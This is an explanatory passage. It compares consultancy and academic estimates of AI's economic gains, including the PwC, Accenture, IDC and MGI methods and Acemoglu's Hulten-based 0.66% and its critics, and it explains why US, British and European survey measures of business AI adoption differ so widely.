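In the first two scenarios, the extra output (15 and 8 points) is a little under half of the assumed productivity gain (33% and 17%). The scenarios differ in other ways, such as how many companies adopt AI, but the assumed gain seems to account for most of the difference in output.

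PwC drew on a study by Czarnitzki and colleagues (2023) of AI and productivity in individual firms. Results for firms don't carry over easily to a whole economy, because a company that uses AI to win customers from a rival may raise its own sales per worker while lowering the rival's. MGI had subtracted 71% of its innovation gains for this reason.

To forecast adoption, PwC simulated companies with responsible, typical or reckless attitudes to AI. In the best scenario about two thirds of companies behaved fully responsibly, and in the worst about two thirds did no more than the law required. PwC's specialists supplied these shares and set the strength of the links in the simulation by "T-shirt sizing", in which a medium effect is twice as strong as a small one and a large effect is twice as strong as a medium one. The simulated companies did not compete with one another, whereas pressure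 from rivals was the main force behind the spread of AI in MGI's adoption model.

The new estimate is more optimistic than it looks because the method changed. In the 2017 estimate, productivity alone added 5.8% to world output by 2030. In the best scenario of the 2025 estimate, the corresponding effect is 15 points by 2035. The baselines may again differ, since PwC reports growth relative to 2023 and the 15 points are therefore probably a share of 2023 output. If the economy grew by 25% without AI between 2023 and 2035, the 15 points would equal 12% of 2035 output, still about twice the productivity effect in the old estimate.

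PwC also combined its AI forecast with a climate forecast. *AI adoption could boost global GDP by an additional 15 percentage points* (2025) estimates that physical climate risks could leave the world economy nearly 7% smaller in 2035 than it would otherwise be. This figure came from a 2024 paper that *Nature* has since retracted. PwC added a note in December 2025 that it might revise its figures. PwC applies the same climate loss to all three scenarios, so a correction would change the forecast size of the economy but hardly affect the differences between the scenarios.

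### Accenture's extra factor of production

For Accenture, Purdy and Daugherty added AI to the growth calculation that economists use to measure TFP. In general form, the sum becomes:

output growth = TFP growth + (labour's share × growth in hours) + (capital's share × growth in capital) + (AI's share × growth in AI)

If AI earns 4% of national income and the amount of AI in use grows by 25% a year, it adds one percentage point to growth each year. If AI earns 1% of income, it adds a quarter of a point. In 2016 nobody could look up AI's share of income or its growth rate, because national accounts had no separate entry for AI. Software and robots were already part of capital, so a modeller who counts them as AI also has to remove them from capital to avoid counting them twice.

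According to PwC's comparison of the methods, Purdy and Daugherty adapted a growth model by the economist Robin Hanson. They assumed that employment would be constant in the long term and that AI would reach half of its technical potential to replace labour. They expected American output to be 35% higher in 2035 than without AI. Automation accounted for about 17 percentage points of this, support for existing workers and equipment for about 14, and total factor productivity for only about 4.

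The new factor therefore produced nearly nine tenths of the gain. There is some reason to treat AI this way, because a program that answers customers' letters does work that a person used to do, and a company can run more copies of it as demand grows, unlike a one-off improvement in how an office is organised. But Accenture's result is little evidence about AI unless its assumptions about the amount of AI and its earnings are right, and the firm had little data to base them on.

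Accenture's $14 trillion also falls between MGI's $13 trillion and PwC's $15.7 trillion, but the similarity of these totals means little because the country results differ so much. Accenture expected AI to add $8.3 trillion to American output in 2035, while PwC expected it to add $3.7 trillion in the United States and Canada together in 2030. The five-year gap can't plausibly account for such a difference.

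### IDC's count of spending

IDC's *The Intertwining Digital Economy* (2024) starts from business spending on AI and divides its effects into three layers. The *direct effect* is the revenue of companies that sell AI, such as the maker of a customer service chatbot. The *indirect effect* includes the revenue of their suppliers, from chip makers to power companies, and the benefits to businesses that use AI. The *induced effect* comes from employees who spend their higher wages on cars and restaurant meals.

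To calculate the knock-on effects, IDC used official tables of what industries buy from one another, much like those in PwC's model. It concluded that every new dollar businesses spend on AI in 2030 will generate $4.60 in indirect and induced effects. If this ratio held for all AI spending that year, the forecast total of $4.9 trillion would be about $0.9 trillion in spending and $4 trillion in knock-on effects.

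Spending is not the same as a gain in output. Suppose an online shop pays $100 for a chatbot, and the chatbot's maker pays $40 of this to a data centre, which pays $15 to a chip maker. The three suppliers' revenues add up to $155, but the shop has bought only $100 worth of service. GDP avoids this double counting by including only the value each company adds to its purchases, which here is $60, $25 and $15.

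Even the $100 may not be extra. Without the chatbot, the shop might have spent the money on advertising or a part-time assistant, which would also have been income for somebody. The electrician who wires the data centre could have wired a hospital instead. Knock-on effects raise total output only if the people and equipment involved would otherwise have been idle. PwC's model allows for this in principle, because a growing industry has to draw workers from elsewhere.

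A cost can also appear as a benefit. If the chatbot saves the shop only $80, the shop has lost $20, yet the direct effect is still $100. If the maker doubles its price, the direct effect doubles although customers get no better service. Many AI projects fail. In a survey by IDC, companies reported an average of 37 trials of generative AI over 12 months. Five of these went into regular use, and the companies considered 68% of those five successful. The suppliers' revenue from the other trials still counts towards the direct effect.

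Only the benefits to businesses that use AI resemble what PwC and MGI tried to measure. IDC's announcement does not separate these benefits from the rest of its total, and they include revenue growth, some of which comes at competitors' expense. Axios noted that IDC's model also leaves out wider changes in jobs and wages.

IDC's method is more useful for estimating how much business activity depends on purchases of AI, which a chip maker or a regional government may want to know. IDC's percentage measures something very different from PwC's 14%, although the statement that AI will "drive 3.5% of global GDP" in 2030 makes the two look comparable.

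### Adding up business uses one by one

The last method starts with individual business problems. In an April 2018 paper, MGI collected more than 400 uses of AI across 19 industries and estimated that they could be worth $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion a year, or 4% to 7% of world output at the time. MGI stated that the figures were not forecasts for any particular period.

One of the uses was predicting demand for consumer goods. Companies usually base these forecasts on past sales, but a program can also include causes of demand, such as the weather or a school holiday. MGI found that this could make forecasts 10% to 20% more accurate. Companies might then cut the cost of holding stock by 5% and raise revenue by 2% to 3%, presumably because popular products would run out less often.

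The table applies the middle of MGI's range to an imaginary biscuit industry with $100 billion in sales and $5 billion in stock costs, then makes three corrections. The share of sales that companies take from one another is MGI's estimate for the whole economy, and the other two percentages are invented. The table illustrates the risks and does not reconstruct MGI's calculation.

| Step | Extra sales | Savings on stock | Total |
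|---|---|---|---|
| Every company adopts, and all the gains count | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Leave out sales taken from other biscuit makers (71%) | $0.73 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.98 billion |
| Subtract flour, packaging and other purchases (60% of sales) | $0.29 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.54 billion |
| Only half of the industry adopts | $0.15 billion | $0.13 billion | $0.27 billion |

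The final figure is a tenth of the first, although the program works equally well in every row. Even the final figure leaves out the price of the program. MGI gave the example of an airline that could speed up boarding with facial recognition but might find the benefit didn't justify the cost.

Adding several uses together also risks counting the same gain twice. MGI also estimated that shops could sell 1% to 2% more by tailoring offers to individual customers. Suppose a supermarket sends a shopper a discount on biscuits, and the biscuits are on the shelf because the manufacturer predicted demand correctly. The sale needed both programs, but the supermarket and the manufacturer would each credit it to their own. With 400 uses there are thousands of possible overlaps, and someone has to judge how much to subtract for them.

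It is also hard to decide how much of the value to credit to AI. MGI found that AI would improve on the results of older statistical methods in 69% of the cases and was necessary in only 16%. It valued AI and the older methods together at $9.5 trillion to $15.4 trillion a year and credited AI with about 40% of that. A supermarket that had never used any of these methods could get the whole gain by starting with AI, while one that already had good statisticians would gain much less.

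The April sum doesn't independently support MGI's $13 trillion estimate of September 2018, because MGI used the same collection of cases to estimate its innovation channel.

In June 2023, MGI used this method again for generative AI and estimated its value at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. This total covered only 63 uses, so each was worth $41 billion to $70 billion on average, compared with about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2018. Broader categories leave fewer overlaps to correct, but each groups companies with very different prospects. The two totals can't simply be added, because MGI had already included better customer service and personalised marketing in 2018, and both are obvious uses for a chatbot.

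The 2023 total has no date either, but MGI's separate estimate of 0.1% to 0.6% a year in extra productivity growth suggests how long it would take to reach. World output was then roughly $100 trillion, so the total of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion was about 2.6% to 4.4% of it. Generative AI would take about seven years to add the higher amount at 0.6% a year, and about 26 years to add even the lower amount at 0.1%.

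## Why some economists expect much smaller gains, and the replies

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects far smaller gains from AI than the consultancies do. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. Under MGI's 2017 forecast for automation, an economy would gain that much in a year or two.

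### Hulten's theorem and the 0.66%

Acemoglu relied on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to Hulten's theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the saving on that task multiplied by the task's share of GDP:

TFP gain = task's share of GDP × share of its cost saved

Suppose translation makes up 1% of an economy and a program cuts its cost by 20%. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.2% less labour and equipment, and use what it saves elsewhere. Even if the program made translation free, the saving on the current amount of translation would be only 1% of the economy.

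The theorem is exact only when changes are small and prices reflect costs. If translation became almost free, people might translate millions of documents that now go untranslated, and the formula would leave out most of that benefit.

Acemoglu used four inputs:

19.9% × 23% × 27% × 53% ≈ 0.66%

The first is the share of GDP that comes from tasks *exposed* to AI, meaning tasks that AI could make much faster, either by doing them or by helping a worker. This share is based on task ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. The second is the share of exposed tasks for which using AI would be profitable. Together they imply that AI will affect only 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years.

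The third input is the labour cost that AI saves on each task. Acemoglu averaged the results of two experiments, which found gains of 14% among customer service workers and 40% in professional writing. The fourth is labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks, because saving on wages doesn't reduce other costs such as rent. Acemoglu's first draft put this share at 57% and arrived at 0.71%, the figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The final result implies a share of about 53%. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu combined these two inputs into a single gain of about 14%, which is easily mistaken for the customer service result.

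He thought even 0.66% might be too high, because both experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. A customer service program can learn from thousands of past conversations in which it is known whether the problem was solved. A doctor's diagnosis depends more on context, and it may take years to find out whether it was right. Allowing for harder tasks brought the first draft's estimate below 0.55%.

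These figures are for TFP, while most of the consultancies' estimates are for output or labour productivity. When TFP rises, companies usually buy more equipment, which raises output per hour further. In their comparison of forecasts, the economists Haskel and Corrado convert Acemoglu's estimate to 0.12 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. The highest forecast they list is McKinsey's 3.5 points from 2023, which covers all kinds of automation. The bottom of McKinsey's range for generative AI alone was 0.1 points, almost the same as Acemoglu's estimate.

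### Where the 23% came from

The second input has the weakest support. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), who studied only computer vision tasks, such as checking products for defects or reading X-rays. They identified 414 of these tasks in American businesses, asked people who knew the work how accurate a replacement would have to be, and compared the cost of a system that accurate with the pay of the workers doing the task.

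One example is a bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients haven't spoiled, which costs the bakery roughly $14,000 a year. Developing a custom vision system would cost about $1.8 million, plus $240,000 a year for maintenance, so the bakers keep the task. Across all businesses, only 23% of the pay for vision tasks goes to tasks for which a system would be worth building.

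That result depends heavily on who builds the system and how quickly costs fall.

| Assumption | Share of pay for vision tasks worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each company builds its own system at the costs of the time | 23% |
| Same, but data and computing are free and a small team is enough | 49% |
| Costs fall by 10% a year | Still under half in 2042 |
| Costs fall by 50% a year | Half by 2026 |
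| One system for each task serves the whole economy | 88% |

Acemoglu used the first row for a ten-year forecast. This assumes that costs stay the same, although Svanberg and colleagues expected them to fall.

His second and third inputs are also poorly matched. The 23% applies to custom systems that replace a worker at a task, while the 27% comes from people using a general chatbot as an assistant. If an employee costs $40 an hour, a $20 monthly chatbot subscription pays for itself once it saves half an hour a month, so the bakery's problem of a large fixed cost spread over very little work hardly arises.

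Svanberg and colleagues argued that their economics would apply to language models too. A chatbot that answers questions about a manufacturer's spare parts needs information about those parts, which somebody has to supply and check. But they acknowledged that language skills carry over between tasks much better than vision skills do, and that companies already have plenty of text to train on. Two of the researchers wrote in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* that after a first wave, further automation would have to wait for large cost reductions or new business models. Selling a chatbot by subscription to millions of companies is one such business model.

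### The consultancies' numbers in the same formula

In March 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate a quarter of American work and add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years. They expected world output to rise by 7%. Their ten-year period starts only once companies have widely adopted AI, whereas Acemoglu's started straight away.

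The next table uses labour productivity for all the estimates, so it leaves out Acemoglu's fourth input. The consultancies and Goldman didn't use his formula, and some of their values are inferred from their published results.

| Estimate | Share of work exposed | Share of that where AI is used | Labour saved there | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 1.2% |
| MGI 2018, machines replacing labour only | 49% | 35% | 65% | 11% |
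| Goldman Sachs 2023 | 25% | 100% | 60% | 15% |
| PwC 2025, best scenario | 100% | 45% | 33% | 15% |

MGI's 65% allows for displaced workers who produce less in their new jobs. PwC's 100% reflects its assumption that AI makes a whole company more productive, so the formula has no separate group of exposed tasks.

Goldman's gain is about 12 times Acemoglu's. Most of the gap comes from the share of exposed work where AI is used, which is 23% in Acemoglu's estimate and more than four times as large in Goldman's. Goldman's exposed share is only 1.3 times as large, and its saving is about twice as large. Exposure and the saving explain more of the gap between Acemoglu and MGI, partly because MGI included robots and other machines as well as AI.

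Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all work affected by AI in each estimate: 4.6% for Acemoglu, compared with 17% for MGI, 25% for Goldman and 45% for PwC. In all three comparisons with Acemoglu, the difference in this share is larger than the difference in savings, so the dispute is mostly about how widely companies will use AI and much less about how well it works where they do.

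Only the productivity part of PwC's 2017 estimate can be broken down this way. It would add 5.8% to world output, which at Acemoglu's 27% saving would require AI in about a fifth of all work. The larger part came from better and more personalised products, which the formula doesn't cover. It doesn't cover MGI's innovation channel either.

### Two recalculations

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula and changed three of the inputs:

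60% × 50% × 40% × 57% ≈ 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year

They raised the share of tasks worth doing with AI to 50%, because computing costs had been falling by 22% a year and Svanberg projected that the share would reach about half within ten years at that rate. In estimating the saving, they included an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was so narrowly defined. They also noted that the customer service workers' gain had risen from 14% in the first month to about 25% after three months.

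Aghion and Bunel's two smaller changes are reasonable, but the largest, raising exposure from 19.9% to 60%, is harder to defend. The 60% figure comes from a study that rated the abilities an occupation requires, while Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from ratings of separate tasks. Frey and Osborne had much the same dispute with their critics, and scoring whole occupations again gives the higher number. Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that the 60% figure was close to a share of GDP. If exposure stays at 19.9% and only the other two inputs change, the gain is 2.3% over ten years, about a third of their result but still more than three times Acemoglu's.

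Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by using the lowest and highest values they found for each input. They also tried a method that needs no task ratings. If AI raised growth as much as information technology did in the United States from the mid-1990s, it would add 0.8 points a year. If it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it would add 1.3 points. This method assumes that AI is comparable to the two most successful examples, which is what the dispute is about.

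Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), three economists at the OECD, made a more detailed estimate in *Miracle or Myth?* They combined task-level gains with each industry's exposure and likely adoption rates, then added up the effects in a model of how industries buy from one another. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. A newer version, whose abstract appears in the Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か* (2025), gives a TFP range of 0.3 to 0.9 points. The lower end of that range is more than four times Acemoglu's figure.

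### New products, new tasks and faster research

Other critics object to the formula itself. The blog post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* goes through the four ways Acemoglu thought AI could raise productivity: taking over tasks from people, helping people with tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks or products. His 0.66% figure covers only the first two.

Leaving out improvements to work that machines already do could matter a great deal. The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that a company replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost about the same, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by at least three percentage points a year in their historical data. At three points a year, a machine that only broke even at first would do the task for about a quarter less after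 ten years. That is close to Acemoglu's 27% saving, so his figure would be sensible if AI improved at the usual pace of machines, but too low if it improved much faster.

New products are difficult to value with any method that starts from a list of today's tasks. In 1995 nobody could have estimated the value of online maps by asking how much time computers would save cartographers. Acemoglu accepted that new tasks could be valuable but doubted that the industry was working on the useful ones. He thought larger gains were possible if developers concentrated on giving reliable information to workers such as nurses and electricians, instead of on human-like conversation. He also warned that some new uses, such as manipulative advertising, could add to GDP while making people worse off. This is a fair point about welfare, but a forecast of GDP should include those uses.

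Faster research could have the largest effect. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread, but growth returned to normal once everybody had one. The electric dynamo led to further inventions and the microscope improved research, so both raised growth for longer. Acemoglu's formula counts only the temporary kind of gain that the light bulb produced, and leaves out gains from further inventions or better research.

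Acemoglu replies that ten years is too short for discoveries made with AI to have much effect on the whole economy. Aghion and Bunel, who believe AI will speed up research, give an example that supports him. An AI system can propose millions of new materials, but laboratories still have to test them. The economist Charles Jones calls such steps "weak links", because the slowest one limits the whole process however fast the others become. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a rival model from the same year allows explosive growth despite the bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Acemoglu's reply is therefore reasonable for a ten-year forecast made in 2024, but it becomes weaker the faster AI takes over the slow steps.

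### Which inputs have changed since 2024

The price of using AI has changed most. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower fall of five to ten times a year.

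A 13-fold fall in a year is a drop of 92%, while the fastest annual fall that Svanberg and colleagues considered was 50%. Putting the 92% straight into their model would be wrong, because computing was a small part of the cost of their systems. Even with free computing and data, only 49% of vision work was worth automating. The rest was spread too thinly over small companies to pay for even a small team of engineers. Epoch's prices are also for answering exam questions and solving chess puzzles. A company has to connect the model to its own records and pay somebody to check the results, and those costs don't fall 13-fold a year.

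Cheaper AI also doesn't always mean smaller bills. *The Price of Progress* found that running the most advanced models had become several times more expensive, because they do far more computing for each answer. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to less than fivefold a year after two years.

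Svanberg's group has since lowered its estimate. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) allowed for companies automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people. This is often the cheapest choice, because going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more than reaching good accuracy. They found that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating when each company had its own system. The share again rises steeply when many companies use the same system. Both the earlier 23% and the new 11% therefore depend on companies mostly building their own AI, and most now buy it.

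Estimates of the saving per task have risen too. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers to project an average productivity gain of 175% on exposed tasks over ten years. Using that figure in Acemoglu's formula gives about 20% more output, if nothing is deducted for tasks where AI wouldn't be profitable.

That result is too high even if the projection is right, because Acemoglu's third input is a saving, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who is 175% more productive finishes a task in 36% of the time, so the saving is 64%, and the formula gives about 7%. Using the productivity gain instead of the saving makes little difference when the gain is 14%, but nearly triples the result when it is 175%.

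Economists' newer forecasts still vary widely, but most are well above Acemoglu's. The lowest in the next table is from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) gives the group's estimate as 1.5% more output by 2035 and 3% by 2055. Haskel based his estimates on investment in software, research and data, and they appear in an abstract of his talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. The AI developer Anthropic started from records of how people use its model Claude (*AI Economics*, 2026).

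| Forecast | What it measures | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP, United States | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | TFP, at its peak | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, newer version | TFP | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Haskel | Labour productivity, Europe | 0.3 |
| Haskel | Labour productivity, United States | Up to 1 |
| Anthropic | Labour productivity | 0.7 to 1.8 |

Anthropic's estimate deserves the most caution because the company sells the product. People also bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so the company's records probably overstate the savings on other work. Haskel's estimate is more useful as a check on Acemoglu's because it doesn't depend on task ratings or on the 23%.

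The next table updates the inputs to Acemoglu's formula one at a time, starting from the values in his first draft. The new exposure figure, 44%, is MGI's 2025 estimate of the share of American working hours that AI agents could automate. The other new values are Aghion and Bunel's.

| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Exposure of 44% instead of 19.9% | 1.6% |
| AI worth using in 50% of exposed tasks instead of 23% | 1.5% |
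| Labour saving of 40% instead of 27% | 1.0% |
| All three | 5.0% |

The gain in the last row is half a percentage point a year, in the lower half of the newer OECD range. The 44% comes from a consultancy and assumes that companies redesign their work, so a sceptic may prefer to keep the earlier exposure figure, which brings the gain back down to the 2.3% calculated earlier.

Acemoglu's 0.66% therefore looks too low, and so does Penn Wharton's estimate, though less clearly. A gain of 2% to 5% over the decade from 2024 is easier to defend. This is still well below Goldman's forecast, which would be about 9% if converted to TFP, and because the decade ends in 2034, it doesn't support the totals the consultancies forecast for 2030. Acemoglu could still be right if checking AI's work takes up most of the time it saves, or if companies in 2034 use AI for only about a twentieth of their work.

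## How statistical offices measure AI use, and why the figures differ

Statistical offices ask companies directly whether they use AI, but the answers depend heavily on the survey. American researchers reported that at the end of 2025, 18% of companies used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of workers were employed at companies using AI. Some of the difference comes from what each survey counts, but the rest is harder to explain.

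### The first official figures

The US Census Bureau first asked about AI-related technologies in its 2018 Annual Business Survey. It sent the survey to about 850,000 companies, and 69% responded. *AI adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed 447,000 usable answers and found that 5.8% of companies had used at least one of five technologies in 2017. These were machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles, such as driverless carts in a warehouse. The figure excludes companies that were only testing a technology, which would have added 1.1 percentage points.

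Weighted by employment, the rate was 18%. This is close to MGI's employment-weighted rate of 20% from the same year, although MGI set a stricter test of use.

The 2018 questionnaire did not mention AI, so a company could count as an AI user if it had an old telephone menu that recognised "yes" and "no". The following year's survey asked about AI by name and defined it. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate of 3.2% from that survey for 2016 to 2018. The two surveys cover overlapping years, so companies can't have abandoned AI in between. The change of question probably explains most of the difference.

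### A survey every two weeks

Since September 2023, the Census Bureau has also asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each year it draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and divides it into six groups. It contacts one group of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business receives the survey every 12 weeks for a year.

Most of the questions are about things like revenue, hiring and demand, so AI enthusiasts have no special reason to reply. But replying is voluntary, and the response rate fell from about 16% in the winter of 2023–24 to about 10% two years later.

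The Census Bureau corrects for uneven response rates by grouping businesses by state, industry and size, and giving more weight to answers from the groups that reply least. Its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) puts all workplaces with 20 or more employees in one size group. If very large companies reply less often than medium-sized ones, the weighting won't correct for it. That hardly affects the share of companies using AI, because there are so few very large companies, but it could distort an employment-weighted rate.

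The original question, which covered the previous two weeks, was "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" A furniture maker that used AI to check boards for cracks would have said yes. One that used a chatbot only to write its adverts would probably have said no. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to ask about AI "in any of its business functions", so both would now count.

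| Date | What the question covered | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| February 2024 | Producing goods or services | 5.4% |
| August 2025 | Producing goods or services | 9.7% |
| **November 2025: new wording** | **Any business function** | **17.3%** |
| December 2025 | Any business function | About 18% |
| May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
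| Reported in December 2026 | Any business function | 25.0% |

The August 2025 figure appears in the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). EIG, an American policy research group, published the first result with the new wording. Lichtenberg (2026) gives the latest figure in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* and warns that figures from before November 2025 aren't directly comparable with later ones.

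*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts adoption at about 10% just before the change. A government shutdown then stopped data collection for six weeks, so the Bureau never asked the old and new questions at the same time. The new wording must still account for nearly all of the jump, because the Bureau kept the sample it had drawn in July and its other methods, and another 7% of businesses are unlikely to have adopted AI in a few weeks.

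As one would expect, the jump was larger in manufacturing (159%) than in professional services (47%), where the service is often a written document and using AI to write it would already have counted.

Measured adoption has risen almost sevenfold since 2023, from 3.7% to 25%, but part of that rise comes from the change in the survey question. The new question initially produced about 1.7 times the old rate. If that ratio still holds, the old question would now give roughly 14%, nearly four times the 2023 rate.

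Businesses also say whether they expect to use AI in six months, and their forecasts have gone from too high to too low. In September 2023, 6.3% expected to be using it by the following spring, but only 5.4% were using it by the end of February. The latest rate is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

The totals don't show how many companies start or stop using AI. Bonney and her colleagues found that 68% of the companies using AI in the winter of 2023–24 expected to be using it six months later, while 15% did not and the rest were unsure. A company that tries a chatbot in March and drops it in May counts as an adopter only if it is surveyed in between.

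The figures also differ in how they treat businesses that answered "do not know". The published rates from the fortnightly survey include these businesses in the total, in effect counting them as non-users, whereas researchers working with the Annual Business Survey left them out. Leaving them out of the fortnightly survey too raises the February 2024 rate from 5.4% to 6.0%. The 6.0% rate is the one to compare with the 3.2% for 2016 to 2018, and it means that adoption had nearly doubled.

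### What 18%, 41% and 78% count

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compared the fortnightly survey with two others. All three results could be right.

Suppose an economy has five companies. One has 80 employees, and 40 of them use a chatbot at work. The other four have five employees each and use no AI. One company in five uses AI, so the firm-weighted rate is 20%. Forty of the 100 workers use it themselves, so the worker rate is 40%. But 80 of the 100 work for the company that uses it, so the employment-weighted rate is 80%.

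The real American economy is similarly lopsided. About 95% of companies have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. The 0.9% of companies with 250 or more employees employ 56%.

The 18% is the firm-weighted rate from the Census Bureau. The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which researchers ask 5,000 to 6,000 people whether they use generative AI for their job. The survey figure leaves out other kinds of AI, such as a program that predicts demand, but it includes people who use a chatbot without telling their employer.

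The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to senior executives. Barrero and colleagues used the same survey for the American part of their research and reported the result as 78% of firms. But according to Allen, that figure is weighted by employment, and the unweighted share of responding companies was 69%. MGI's "20 percent of firms" in 2017 was easy to misread in the same way.

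### Why weighting explains only a quarter of the gap

Allen thought the biggest cause of the differences was probably what each survey counted and which companies it sampled. The Census Bureau's employment-weighted figure, published a few weeks later, makes this hard to accept. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a special set of AI questions that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. It also found that 18% of companies used AI, and weighting by employment raised the rate to only 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%.

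Giving large companies even more weight wouldn't raise the rate to 78%. In the spring of 2026, 37% of companies with at least 250 employees said they used AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The highest rates in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, for very large companies in information, professional services and finance, reach only 60% to 70% when weighted by employment.

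Part of the remaining 46 points must come from the wording of the questions. The Atlanta Fed asked executives which of seven categories of AI their company was using. The categories included robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other", so some companies may have counted as AI users because of machines that the Census Bureau's respondents wouldn't call AI. A list also reminds people of specific uses. A finance director who would answer no to a general question about AI might tick "visual content creation" because the marketing team makes pictures with AI.

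Loose categories can't fully explain the difference, however. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, the employment-weighted rate for large language models alone, the technology behind chatbots, was 54%. That is 22 points higher than the Census Bureau's rate for all types of AI.

The people who answer also differ. The Atlanta Fed recruits executives by telephone and checks who they are, and 70% of its respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The Census Bureau usually writes to a company's email address. When it tested its questions in 2023, some respondents worked in accounts and didn't know the company's technical plans.

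Such people tended to choose "do not know", and they often worked at large companies. In the winter of 2023–24, businesses that couldn't say whether they used AI had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 for users and 19 for non-users. Businesses that couldn't say whether they used AI now or would use it in the next six months employed 19% of all workers. If that share was the same two years later, leaving these businesses out would raise the employment-weighted rate from 32% to about 39%.

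Some respondents may also have a higher threshold for saying yes. The Census Bureau designed its original question to capture significant use, and Allen suggests that businesses may still read the new one that way, which would make the Bureau's rate too low. Executives may feel pressure to report AI use because investors and boards expect it, which would make the Atlanta Fed's rate too high.

Workers' answers can help judge between the two. If 41% of workers use generative AI in their jobs, at least 41% must work somewhere that AI is used. The Census Bureau's 32% is therefore too low. It rises to 41% when the question is whether workers use AI in their tasks, rather than whether the business does, but this would match the worker survey only if every employee of those companies used AI. At 78%, about half of them would, which is far more plausible.

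This test is only approximate, because the worker survey includes government employees and the company surveys don't. The 78% is also based on a small sample. The Atlanta Fed received 1,032 answers, about 280 of them from companies with at least 250 employees, while the Census Bureau probably had more than 2,000 from companies of that size. Still, the share of people who work at companies where anybody uses AI is probably closer to 78% than to 32%. The lower figure is more useful as a measure of companies that regard AI as part of how they do business.

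Surveys in Britain differ even more. Barrero and colleagues found that 71% of British companies were using AI around the end of 2025, whereas the Office for National Statistics estimated 9% for 2023. Growth in AI use explains some of the gap. The rate in Barrero and colleagues' survey of executives rose by ten points during 2025, but at that pace it would still have been around 50% in 2023.

### European rates

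Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported that 20% of companies used AI in 2025. This is close to the American rate, but Eurostat covers only companies with at least ten employees, while more than half of American companies have fewer than five. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that smaller companies were less likely than larger ones to use AI in every European country studied, so including the smallest companies would probably lower the European figure.

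Eurostat counts a company as an AI user if it uses at least one AI technology. An IT manager usually answers the survey, and is more likely than an accountant to know about a fraud detector running in the background, but may not know that the sales team has started using a chatbot.

Finland's rate is much higher than the American one. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in a year. Among Finnish companies with at least 100 employees, 83% used AI in the spring of 2026. In the American survey at about the same time, the rate was 32% for companies with 100 to 249 employees and 37% for larger ones.

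Company size can't explain a gap that wide. Finland was well ahead of the EU average in 2025, so some of the gap must be real, but Finnish companies probably don't use AI at more than twice the rate of American ones of the same size. The American survey probably misses a good deal of AI use, as the comparison with workers' answers also suggests.

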